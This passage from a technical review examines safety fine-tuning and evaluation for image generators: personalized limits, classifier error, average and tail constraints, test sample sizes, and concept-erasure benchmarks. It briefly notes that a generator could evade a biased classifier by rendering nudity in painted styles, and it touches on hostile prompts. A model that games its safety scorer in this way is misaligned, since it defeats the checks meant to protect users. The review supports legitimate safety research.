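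The choice of annotators can change whether a picture is blocked. If women rate a picture 3 for harm and men rate it 2, a panel that is 80% men gives it an average of 2.2 and a balanced panel gives it 2.5. A cut-off of 2.4 would block the picture only if the balanced panel rated it.

### Letting users set the limit

Lei and colleagues argue that no single limit suits everyone. A medical educator needs accurate anatomical images that a general filter might block, while a parent may want a stricter filter than most adults do. Their method, Personalized Safety Alignment (PSA), gives the generator a description of the user along with the prompt.

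GPT-4.1-mini inferred which kinds of content each of 1,000 simulated users, who differed in age, religion and health conditions, would accept. Training then used Diffusion-DPO with preference labels that depend on the user. For a harmful prompt, the safe picture is labeled as preferred if the user has banned that kind of content, and the labels are swapped if the user allows it, which trains the model to favor the unsafe picture. The labels vary by user for seven categories, including violence and sexuality. Illegal activity, copyright infringement and political misinformation are off limits for everyone.

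The personal limits worked only partly. The table shows the share of pictures flagged by Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language judge, on harmful prompts.

| Generator | Original model | Most permissive profile | Strictest profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 78.5% | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| SDXL | 84.2% | 33.0% | 12.4% |

The most permissive profile bans only non-consensual content, yet it cut the share of images flagged by more than half on both generators. On Stable Diffusion v1.5 it was almost as restrictive as the profile of a five-year-old. Some of the test prompts probably fall in categories banned for everyone, but the drop looks too large for that alone to explain it. Much of the training seems to have made the model safer for all users, whatever their profile.

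The group also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each picture avoided what the user had banned and showed what the user had allowed. On SDXL, 68.4% passed, compared with 57.2% for AlignGuard with prompts rewritten for each user. GPT-4.1-mini had also inferred the users' preferences, so part of this result may reflect its agreement with itself. However, its judgments matched the majority of three human experts in 84.2% of 120 cases.

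The simulated users are also weak evidence about real ones, because GPT-4.1-mini's prediction of what a young Christian man with depression wants to see may be a stereotype. Lei and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend that real products let people choose their own settings instead of inferring them from demographic details.

Personal settings make most sense for harm to the viewer. An adult can choose to tolerate gore, but can't accept a fake nude on behalf of the woman it depicts. Lei and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard that no user can switch off. A constrained method could use a separate score for each category of harm to viewers and let each user set the thresholds.

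### How often the scores are wrong

The next table shows the best F1 score that any of the eight classifiers in *UnsafeBench* achieved in each category, alongside the annotator agreement in Lei and colleagues' study.

| Category | Best F1 in *UnsafeBench* | Agreement on whether the concept is shown (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Shocking | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.84 |
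| Violence | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Harassment | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.81 |

People agreed almost as well on hate and self-harm as on sexual content, but the classifiers did far worse on hate and self-harm. This suggests that classifiers have more trouble than people recognising these subjects, although the two studies used different pictures and asked different questions. For hate, Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

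Such false alarms can make a constraint impossible to meet. The safe pictures in this test came from searches for unsafe keywords, so many probably resembled unsafe ones, such as a photograph of an anti-racism protest. Suppose a developer trains on prompts that produce similar pictures and uses Q16 to limit hateful content to 1%. Even a generator that drew nothing hateful would have a measured rate of 16.6%. The multiplier would keep rising until the model stopped drawing protests, memorials and anything else that set off false alarms.

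Classifiers trained on photographs also do worse on generated images. For sexual content, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.83 on real images to 0.73 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.65 to 0.60. They often missed nudity in an artistic style. To test this, Qu and colleagues redrew unsafe photographs as oil paintings and checked that the content was unchanged. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger. A generator trained against such a classifier could therefore lower its penalty by producing nudity in the style of an oil painting.

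The *UnsafeBench* figures are also somewhat optimistic for training, because the researchers removed pictures they couldn't label, such as blurry ones, whereas a cost model has to score everything the generator produces. The removed pictures made up 13% of the real images and 29% of the generated ones.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that NudeNet and Q16 frequently classify meaningless noise as safe, which matters when training damages the generator. The paper replaces the safe and unsafe verdicts with four labels: full violation, partial violation, safe and still fitting the prompt, and irrelevant. These finer labels are harder to assign correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B matched the human majority in 62.2% of cases with four labels and in 82.6% after two of the labels were merged. For training, a simpler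 solution is to have the safety cost measure only harm and leave irrelevance to the reward or the KL penalty.

Newer judges are more accurate than most of the classifiers in these comparisons. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, a commercial moderation service matched the human labels on 89.2% of the 400 pictures, compared with 59.0% for Stable Diffusion's filter. Lei and colleagues compared the usual combination of Q16 and NudeNet with Qwen3-VL-8B, using human labels as the reference. On standard harmful prompts, the combination had an F1 score of 0.88 and Qwen3-VL-8B had 0.94. On pictures of propaganda, copyrighted characters and political misinformation, the combination scored 0.61 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.89.

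A limit such as 1% can mean different things under different scorers. On Lei and colleagues' prompts, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 58% of SDXL's pictures and Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 84%. A company that publishes a limit should also name the scorer, or outsiders can't check whether its model complies.

High agreement between judges can also be misleading. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o to label images independently and kept only the images they agreed on. This gives cleaner labels but removes the disputed images, which are often the ones a developer most needs to get right. A cost model that does well on the remaining images may still do badly on images near the limit.

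### Scoring narrow categories

Someone who favours constraints can accept most of these difficulties and still argue that developers don't need to score harm in general. A developer can pick narrow categories with visible features, such as exposed genitals or severed limbs, and limit each one separately. Lei and colleagues' figures support this, since their annotators agreed well on whether a named concept was present, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 in all ten categories.

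The classifier results only partly support it. Of the classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, NudeNet has the narrowest target and had the lowest F1 score on sexual content, at 0.62. This may be partly because a nudity detector misses pictures that are sexual without nudity. But NudeNet also missed plain nudity in unfamiliar styles. A clear visual definition is also not enough by itself, since both Q16 and GPT-4V overlooked swastika tattoos.

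The remaining errors limit how strict a constraint can be. In the running example, 8% of the pictures are unsafe and the developer wants at most 1%. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.85 misses 15% of unsafe pictures if it makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Training could then remove every picture it flags and still leave 1.3% unsafe, so the measured rate would be zero even though the model exceeded the limit. Under the same assumption, a judge with an F1 score of 0.94 would leave about 0.5%. Both calculations also assume that the generator doesn't learn to produce more of the unsafe pictures that the classifier misses.

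Current judges may therefore be good enough to support a limit of about 1% on nudity or other plainly visible content, if the developer tests them on the generator's own pictures before and after training. They can't support a limit of one in a million. For hate and self-harm, the *UnsafeBench* scores are too low for even a 1% limit, and a developer would need evidence that a newer judge does better on those two categories.

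A narrow category, such as exposed genitals, is easier to score because it ignores whether the picture is medical, artistic or abusive. Treating all three alike makes scoring more reliable, but it also excludes anatomy drawings and classical nudes. Narrowing the category doesn't help with consent, which isn't visible in the picture.

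## What a limit on the average guarantees

Even if the harm score is perfectly accurate, a limit on the average does not determine how severe the remaining harm is or which prompts produce it. With a yes-or-no cost, a limit of 1% caps the probability of an unsafe picture over the training prompts as a whole, but not for any particular prompt. With a graded cost, the guarantee is even weaker, because low-cost pictures can offset high-cost ones.

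### Harmless outputs that offset harmful ones

The cost models in Safe RLHF and SC-DPO give harmless outputs negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful outputs in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a chatbot gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

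The same thing happened with real chatbots. Peng and colleagues tested two models trained with Safe RLHF. One had an average cost of −12.5, yet 9% of its answers had costs above 0. The other averaged −6.9, and 23% of its answers had costs above 0.

Their remedy is to replace each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$ before averaging, so that a very harmless answer can't offset a harmful one. The share of answers within the limit rose from 91% to 96% on one model and from 77% to 91% on the other, and both models were also more helpful than with Safe RLHF. However, the cost model that scored these answers had also guided the training. In a separate test on mostly different prompts, GPT-4 rated only 72% and 69% of the new models' answers safe, compared with 51% and 46% for Safe RLHF.

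*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also sets negative values to zero, but only after averaging. For costs of −10 and 5, its penalty is therefore zero, while Peng's is 2.5 times the weight.

When no cost is negative, a limit on the average cost also limits how many pictures can be severely harmful. If the average is at most $d$, then at most a share $d/s$ of the pictures can have a cost of $s$ or more. For example, an average of 0.1 allows a cost of 10 or more in at most 1 picture in 100. But the limit can't distinguish many mild pictures from a few severe ones. Suppose that in every 100 pictures, generator A makes 10 slightly suggestive ones with a cost of 1 each, and generator B makes one extremely violent one with a cost of 10. If all their other pictures have a cost of 0, both generators have an average of 0.1.

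| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pictures with a cost above 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Pictures with a cost of 5 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

Most people would consider B more dangerous, but a limit on the average cost does not distinguish between the two. A limit on the share of pictures with a cost above 0 is easier for B to meet.

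### The same limit for different prompts

A model can meet a 1% limit by being safe on 99% of prompts and producing a harmful picture every time on the other 1%. Someone who knows one of those prompts can get as many harmful pictures as they like.

Training a model to meet a limit on average harm tends to leave the harm unevenly spread across prompts, though less extremely. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary and produce unsafe pictures 4% of the time, while the other 5% are explicit and produce them 84% of the time. The overall rate is then 8%, as in the earlier example. The closest model within the limit applies one multiplier to all prompts, so it divides the odds of an unsafe picture by the same number for each prompt. Lowering the overall rate to 1% requires dividing the odds by about 26. The rate then falls to 0.16% on ordinary prompts, but it is still 17% on explicit ones.

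The overall rate also changes when the mix of prompts changes. If explicit requests rise from 5% to 20% of the traffic after release, the rate goes from 1% to 3.5% without any change in the model. A published limit therefore needs to include the prompt mix it applies to.

### Separate limits for groups and severity levels

Separate limits for ordinary and explicit prompts, each with its own multiplier, solve much of this problem. In the example, a 1% limit on each group would raise the weight for explicit prompts from 3.25 to 6.25 and lower the weight for ordinary prompts to 1.42. That would let the rate for ordinary prompts rise from 0.16% to 1%, so the developer would probably want a stricter limit for them.

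Even when each prompt group has its own limits, harm can concentrate inside a group, and a user can disguise an explicit request so that it counts as ordinary. Smaller groups reduce the concentration of harm, but each group needs enough pictures in training and testing to estimate its rate of harm. With a separate limit for each combination, four prompt groups and four categories of harm already require 16 limits.

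Severity needs limits of its own. A developer could allow suggestive pictures in 1 of 100 cases and extreme violence in 1 of 100,000:

$$P(C\ge s_1)\le 0.01,\qquad P(C\ge s_2)\le 0.00001$$

Each severity level has its own limit on the average of a yes-or-no cost, which is 1 when a picture reaches that level and 0 otherwise. The limit therefore caps the share of pictures that reach the level, and mild and severe pictures can no longer offset each other. The scorer only has to detect whether a picture reaches each level. The limits don't account for how far a picture goes past the highest level, but adding higher levels can fix that.

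### Limits on the worst outcomes

A limit on the worst outcomes takes the distance past the level into account. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average cost of the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)=\min_h\Big\{h+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-h)\big]\Big\}$$

The best threshold $h$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. The two generators in the table tie on the worst 10% but differ tenfold on the worst 1%, so whether the measure distinguishes them depends on $q$.

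CVaR adds nothing when the cost is yes-or-no. If 1% of pictures are unsafe, the worst 10% have an average cost of 0.1, so limiting that average to 0.1 is the same as limiting the rate to 1%. CVaR is useful only when the size of a cost measures how bad a picture is, and costs learned from rankings measure that poorly. For most image developers, separate probability limits at named severity levels seem safer.

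*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train an image generator on its worst outcomes in a single fine-tuning run. The method first uses pictures from the pretrained model to find the reward threshold, then fine-tunes with a penalty only on pictures whose reward falls below it. It balances the worst outcomes against the KL divergence from the pretrained model and doesn't enforce a stated limit.

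In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the full distribution of a chatbot's costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the chatbot would be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, subtract them pair by pair, and require the average improvement to reach a target. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes that average depend more on the worst answers.

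This sum counts improvements and ignores deterioration, so a model could reach the target by making most answers much safer while its worst answers became worse. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee for the average or the tail holds in full only if no part of the range deteriorates. They say this condition is typically close to true by the end of training.

The version based on CVaR gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the cost model that both used in training. Its worst answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%. Those figures varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the difference is little evidence that either method is better.

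### Reducing tail risk during sampling

A method from October 2026 applies CVaR to image generation without retraining the generator. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, combine the average cost with the average of the worst outcomes:

$$(1-\nu)\,\mathbb{E}[C]+\nu\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)$$

The number $\nu$ runs from 0, which considers only the average, to 1, which considers only the tail. They add $\tau$ times the path-wise KL from the original model and minimise the total. For any fixed threshold $h$, this is the familiar problem of lowering an average, but with an adjusted cost:

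$$C_h=(1-\nu)\,C+\nu\Big(h+\frac{\max(0,\,C-h)}{q}\Big)$$

The best model multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{-C_h/\tau}$ and rescales. To approximate it, the developer

- generates and scores pictures with the original model and searches for the best $h$;
- trains a network to predict a finished picture's adjusted cost from a noisy latent;
- draws several candidates for the next latent at each denoising step and picks one at random, favouring those with low predicted costs.

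With $\nu=1$, $q=0.2$, $\tau=1$ and a threshold of 2, a picture with a cost of 3 keeps only 0.7% of its original probability before rescaling. Pictures with costs of 1 and 2 stay in their original proportions. A method based on the average alone would keep 5% of the probability of a picture with a cost of 3, but it would also favour pictures with a cost of 1 over those with a cost of 2.

The search for $h$ can settle on the wrong threshold. Wang and colleagues state that the equivalent search in their method always has a single best point that simple methods can find, but Liang and Yu correctly show that the curve isn't always convex. For example, it isn't convex when costs fall into two clusters with nothing between them. This matters for safety because a cost model that separates safe from unsafe pictures well will produce such clusters. Liang and Yu add a quadratic term that makes the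 curve convex, which shifts the answer slightly.

### What the finite-sample guarantee covers

Liang and Yu's main theorem concerns how close the sampler comes to the ideal model. It measures the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any kind of picture. For $\nu=1$, with a probability chosen in advance, the distance is at most

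$$\frac{e^{R/(\tau q)}}{2\tau}\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_V+\frac{\varepsilon_h}{4\tau q}$$

where $R$ is the range of possible costs, $T$ the number of denoising steps, $\varepsilon_V$ the error in the predicted costs and $\varepsilon_h$ the error in the threshold. Both errors shrink as the number of training samples grows.

The theorem assumes that costs are bounded, that the curve for $h$ is strongly convex after the quadratic correction, and that a linear model with fixed features can exactly represent the quantity behind the predictions. It also assumes that the sampler draws from the ideal distribution at every step. In the image experiments, Liang and Yu used neural networks for the predictions, chose among 20 candidates per step and left out the quadratic term, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those results.

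The bound also becomes useless for rare harms. With costs between 0 and 1, $\tau=1$, 50 steps and the worst 20% of pictures, the bound is below 1, the largest possible distance, only if the prediction error is below 0.002. For the worst 1%, the bound multiplies the error by about $10^{44}$.

Even a small distance from the ideal model wouldn't set a safety limit, because the ideal model itself has no stated limit on its share of unsafe pictures. A distance of 0.01 allows that share to be one percentage point higher than in the ideal model. The developer chooses $\nu$, $q$ and $\tau$ and then has to measure how much harm remains, as with a fixed penalty.

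### Cats, dogs and rabbits

Liang and Yu tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompts "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and did not test it on harmful images. They tried to improve two scores, one for how small a picture's JPEG file is and one for how highly an aesthetic model rates it. They set $\nu=1$ and looked at the worst 20% of pictures. SVDD, the method they extended, picks among candidates in the same way but accounts only for the average.

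| Pictures of cats | Average file size | File size, worst fifth | Aesthetic score, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.0 | 123.4 | 5.46 |
| SVDD | 73.0 | 89.7 | 5.52 |
| Liang and Yu's method | 67.1 | 78.4 | 5.53 |

The method clearly reduced the largest files, but the aesthetic gain was tiny. Liang and Yu caution that smaller files don't show that the pictures are better, because a file can shrink when a picture has less detail and smoother surfaces. The average also improved, but that isn't guaranteed. With another sampler, the average got worse, from 60.0 to 64.5, while the worst fifth improved slightly, from 74.6 to 73.6.

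These tests are very different from cases where harm is rare. Every picture has a file size, and file size varies smoothly, so the prediction network has plenty of examples to learn from. If 8% of pictures are unsafe, the worst fifth contains all of them along with many safe ones. But if only 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, almost the whole fifth is safe, and the developer would need a much smaller $q$ and many more pictures to train the network.

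In another test on artificial two-dimensional data, 19.4% of the original model's samples exceeded a high cost level. SVDD reduced this to 2.0%, and the new method produced no such samples. Liang and Yu note that this doesn't prove the probability of such a sample is zero.

### How many pictures a test needs

How much can a tester conclude from seeing no unsafe pictures? If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent pictures are all safe is $(1-p)^n$. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

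$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The times below assume 1.5 seconds per picture, roughly the speed of Liang and Yu's sampler on one GPU.

| Rate to rule out | Pictures needed, all safe | Time to generate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 52 days |

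A limit of 0.1% is thus easy to test, while one in a million takes serious effort even before anyone checks the pictures.

A model also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. At a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 pictures will include at least one unsafe picture 78% of the time. For a 90% chance of a clean test, the rate has to be about 1 in 28,000. If one unsafe picture appears, the tester can only say that the rate is below 0.16%. Repeating the test until a batch is clean would invalidate the 95% confidence level, so the tester should fix the number of pictures in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* seeks this kind of guarantee for chatbots, but for an average in which harmless answers can offset harmful ones.

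The pictures must also come from separate, randomly chosen prompts. With the model that always produces harm on 1% of prompts, a tester who draws 30 prompts and makes 100 pictures from each will miss all the bad prompts 74% of the time, despite having 3,000 pictures. With 3,000 different prompts, missing them all is practically impossible. The result still applies only to the mix of prompts the tester drew from, and a separate claim about each of 20 groups would take 60,000 pictures.

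### When the detector misses one in ten

The calculation so far assumes a perfect detector. If the detector misses one unsafe picture in ten, at random, it flags pictures at a rate of $0.9p$, and 3,000 pictures without a flag show only that $p$ is below about 0.11%. About 3,330 pictures without a flag restore the original bound, so random misses weaken the guarantee only slightly.

Misses are rarely random, though, since detectors often overlook nudity in an artistic style. Suppose 8% of the original model's pictures are unsafe and the detector misses a tenth of the unsafe ones, all of them paintings. If training against this detector removes everything it flags, 0.8 unsafe paintings remain for every 92 safe pictures, a rate of 0.86%. The same detector then flags none of 3,000 pictures from the trained model, and the tester concludes that the unsafe rate is below 0.11%. The true rate is nearly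 eight times that limit, and testing more pictures with this detector would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

For a limit of 0.1%, the simplest protection is to have people look at all 3,000 pictures. For stricter limits that becomes impractical, so the developer can instead run a second detector that was not used in training and have people check everything it flags, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample can reveal a common blind spot but not a very rare one.

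### The defence of averages

The alternatives to a limit on the average also rely on averages. A probability limit is the average of a yes-or-no cost, and CVaR becomes an average once its threshold is fixed. Peng and colleagues want every answer to be safe, but they call the search for such a model "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)" and train on the average of the positive costs instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits the average because a limit on every answer would make training depend on the single worst violation, which the paper calls brittle. An average uses every picture in the batch, so the training signal is steadier.

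Some goals also make sense only for a group of pictures, such as the balance between male and female doctors. Hadou and colleagues note that correcting samples one at a time can exclude solutions that meet a requirement only on average. This is a reason to limit the average when the goal is balance, but not when the goal is to prevent fake nudes.

An average is also easier to audit than a guarantee about every picture, because no sample can confirm that a model never produces an unsafe picture, although a single unsafe picture can disprove it. A tail average is harder to audit than the rate of unsafe pictures, because the worst 1% of 3,000 pictures is only 30, and the result depends on how the cost model spaces its scores.

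A buyer or regulator can also use rates to compare two models on the same prompts. A tester needs about 4,700 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

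## What safety fine-tuning has achieved and what it costs

Fine-tuning can remove most of the nudity that an older image generator produces for explicit prompts, and several groups have confirmed this for methods they didn't invent. The results are weaker for other kinds of harm, for prompts designed to get around the training, and for models that someone trains further. The methods are also hard to rank, because papers that use the same prompts often count different things.

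### The I2P prompts

Most of these papers test safety on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski's group published with SLD. According to *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025), the group collected its 4,703 prompts through keyword searches on lexica.art, a website where people share prompts. The dataset specifies a random seed and a guidance weight for each prompt. Each model usually generates one image per prompt with these settings, as in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

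A keyword search also finds many harmless prompts. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o keep only the unsafe ones, 229 remained, or about 5%. *ScaleErasure* (2026) instead uses the 931 prompts with a sexual label, and other groups use the whole set. The measured failure rate depends heavily on which set is used. If a generator draws nudity for 200 prompts that appear in all three sets, and for no others, its failure rate is 4% on the full set, 21% on the sexual prompts and 87% on the 229.

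### One erasure method, four safety scores

Some researchers add up the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects, while others report the share of pictures that a detector flags. Hu and colleagues measure how many of the exposed parts in the original model's picture disappear from the new model's picture, averaged over prompts. Suppose 10 of a generator's 100 pictures are nudes, each nude shows three exposed parts, and training reduces that to one. The number of exposed parts falls by two-thirds, but 10% of the pictures still contain nudity.

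The scores can differ widely, as they do for UCE, one of the concept erasure methods in the AlignGuard comparison. Liu's and Kumar's groups tested it earlier, and Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, tested it on Z-Image Turbo, a recent 6-billion-parameter generator.

| Tested by | Generator | What the test counted on I2P | Original model | With UCE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
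| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Flagged pictures | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Inappropriate pictures | 48.9% | 31.3% | 36% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Exposed body parts | 646 | 182 | 72% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Z-Image Turbo | Exposed body parts | 649 | 157 | 76% |

UCE looks about four times as effective in the last row as in the first. The body-part counts cover only nudity, while the shares of pictures also cover violence, hate and other harms that erasure handles less well.

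Even a count of body parts depends on which parts are included. In Jiang's test, three-quarters of the original model's detections belonged to a "common" category that isn't specific to either sex. Z-Erase, the method from Jiang's group, had a total of 161 detections, almost the same as UCE. But 52 of these were of specifically female or male parts, compared with 28 for UCE, so a definition of nudity limited to those parts would put UCE clearly ahead.

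### Measuring what happens to other pictures

Researchers usually check prompt fidelity with CLIPScore on everyday captions from the COCO dataset. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), this score mainly reflects overall usability and doesn't show whether the model can still draw concepts close to the erased one. The paper therefore also tests related concepts, such as whether a model that has unlearned guns can still draw a camera.

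FID scores differ between papers even for the same unmodified model. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 13.5 in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) and 37.4 in the paper by Kumar's group. One reason may be the number of pictures, since small samples push FID up. Hu and colleagues compare the new model's pictures with the original model's instead of with real photographs, so an unchanged model would score zero. ESD, another erasure method, has an FID of 14.1 in Park's paper and 47.2 in Hu's, though nothing suggests that it did more damage in Hu's test.

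LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, usually pictures that the original and retrained models generate from the same prompt and seed. It is a strict test because a retrained model could generate dogs with exactly the same distribution as before but produce a different dog than the original did from each seed. Its LPIPS would be high even though its KL divergence from the original model was zero.

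### Concept erasure in other people's tests

Concept erasure needs neither a cost model nor labelled pictures, only the name of what the model should stop drawing. ESD trains the network's prediction for an unwanted concept $c$ towards the target

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the concept shifts the image, and the trained model moves the opposite way with strength $\eta$. SLD makes a similar correction during sampling, while ESD builds it into the weights. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula instead of training them gradually, and MACE combines this kind of edit with fine-tuning.

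*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark with 13 metrics, tested five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, explicit content and copyrighted material. The methods worked poorly when a prompt referred to the erased concept indirectly. For example, a model that has unlearned "church" might still draw one when prompted for a village wedding. The methods also degraded images of harmless concepts that look similar to the erased one, and some made gender and ethnic bias worse than in the original model. A test that uses only direct prompts and COCO captions would miss these problems.

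Most published results are also for Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5, which are years old. Jiang's group found that the usual fine-tuning methods made Z-Image Turbo, a newer generator, produce noise. Older generators handle the prompt in separate cross-attention layers, but Z-Image Turbo uses the same attention weights for words and picture, so suppressing a word also damages image generation. The group fixed this by applying the trained changes only to the text part of the network's input, which let it test older methods on Z-Image Turbo. The FID and CLIPScore columns are for the models trained to remove nudity.

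| Z-Image Turbo | Nudity detections | Violence detections | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 649 | 1,086 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 668 | 32.0 | 27.1 |
| MACE | 199 | 382 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| UCE | 157 | 561 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 324 | 26.5 | 31.3 |

Z-Erase's first place calls for some caution, because Jiang's group designed both Z-Erase and the fix that the other methods relied on. The results for MACE are more convincing, because the group had no reason to favor a rival method. MACE reduced nudity detections by 69% on a type of generator that its developers hadn't designed it for, with a modest loss of quality.

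The group also had 30 people rate the pictures, because a detector can't distinguish a clean removal from a picture so damaged that nothing is left to detect. Z-Erase had the best overall ratings.

### What happens to harmless requests

Hu and colleagues argue that changing the denoising network makes it hard to protect pictures for safe prompts, because the same network draws both kinds of picture. SafeText therefore leaves the denoiser alone and trains only the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into vectors. If $\tau$ is the original encoder and $\tau'$ the new one, training minimises

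$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe }y}\,\big\|\tau'(y)-\tau(y)\big\|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe }y}\,\big|\cos\big(\tau'(y),\tau(y)\big)\big|$$

The first term keeps the vectors of safe prompts where they were. The second turns the vectors of unsafe prompts to right angles with their original positions, so the denoiser no longer receives the original request. The researchers fixed the weight at $\lambda=0.2$, trained on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts, and compared SafeText with existing methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

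| Method | Nudity removed on 229 I2P prompts | LPIPS on COCO captions (lower is better) | FID from the original model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 74.1% | 0.572 | 53.0 |
| ESD | 86.7% | 0.502 | 47.2 |
| MACE | 90.8% | 0.522 | 53.9 |
| SafeGen | 88.6% | 0.581 | 54.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.0% | 0.512 | 48.6 |
| SafeText | 99.0% | 0.218 | 28.4 |

SafeText changes harmless pictures much less than the other methods do. AdvUnlearn also trains only the text encoder, but its LPIPS is about the same as ESD's, so training only the encoder is not enough to protect harmless pictures. SafeText's advantage probably comes from the first term of its loss, which directly trains the encoder to keep its output for safe prompts unchanged. The comparison also favours SafeText somewhat, because SLD and SafeGen were run at their strongest settings.

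On five other generators, SafeText removed 90% to 95% of the nudity on the I2P prompts. The researchers measured only whether nudity disappeared, not whether the new picture was related to the request. Unlike AlignGuard's paired pictures, turning a prompt's vector by 90 degrees doesn't specify what the model should draw instead.

The harmless prompts in these tests were also easy cases. The training prompts came with a rating from 0 to 32 for how unsafe they were. Hu's group used those rated 1 or below as safe and those above 8 as unsafe, and dropped the rest. The training data may therefore lack the prompts where overcaution is most likely, such as a classical nude or a crowded beach. Two of the three harmless test sets consist of ordinary captions, which are unlikely to include many such prompts either.

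*OVERT* (2025) tests for overcaution using 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 1,785 harmful ones. Generators that respond safely to more of the harmful prompts tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. The benchmark compares complete text-to-image models instead of different ways of fine-tuning the same model, so it doesn't show which training method causes the least overcaution. The researchers also tried rewriting the prompts to avoid refusals, but this often changed their meaning.

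*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) tries to limit the damage within each picture. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a reward for fixing a problem, such as oversexualised content, and adds a loss that discourages changes outside the region where the problem appears. For the beach request, this would mean changing a swimmer's clothing while keeping the sea, the light and the other people. The paper calls this loss a "regional constraint", but it is a penalty with a fixed weight, set at 0.0005 for the safety reward. It suits harm confined to part of the picture, and offers much less protection when the whole scene is the problem or when a picture is harmful only in combination with its prompt.

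How much safety training worsens image generation depends largely on the strength of the training. *PromptSafe* (2025) varied a fixed safety weight and found that the share of unsafe pictures fell from 66.5% at a weight of 0.1 to 1.0% at 0.8, while the pictures matched their prompts less well. Raising the weight above 0.8 did not improve safety further.

### Safety under hostile prompts

A hostile prompt is designed to make a safety-trained model draw what its developers wanted to prevent. Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that word-based erasure is especially vulnerable to such prompts, because it suppresses the model's response to certain wordings but leaves it able to draw the content. Their method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), trains on pictures instead.

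To make each training pair, the group generated an unsafe picture, added some noise to it, and removed the noise while steering away from the unsafe concept. The two pictures share most of their layout, as in SC-DPO's pairs. Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss and leaves the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, unchanged.

With only the KL penalty implicit in that loss, strong safety training made ordinary pictures unrecognisable. The group therefore added a second penalty, $\|\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$, which keeps the model's prediction close to the reference model's when the input is pure noise.

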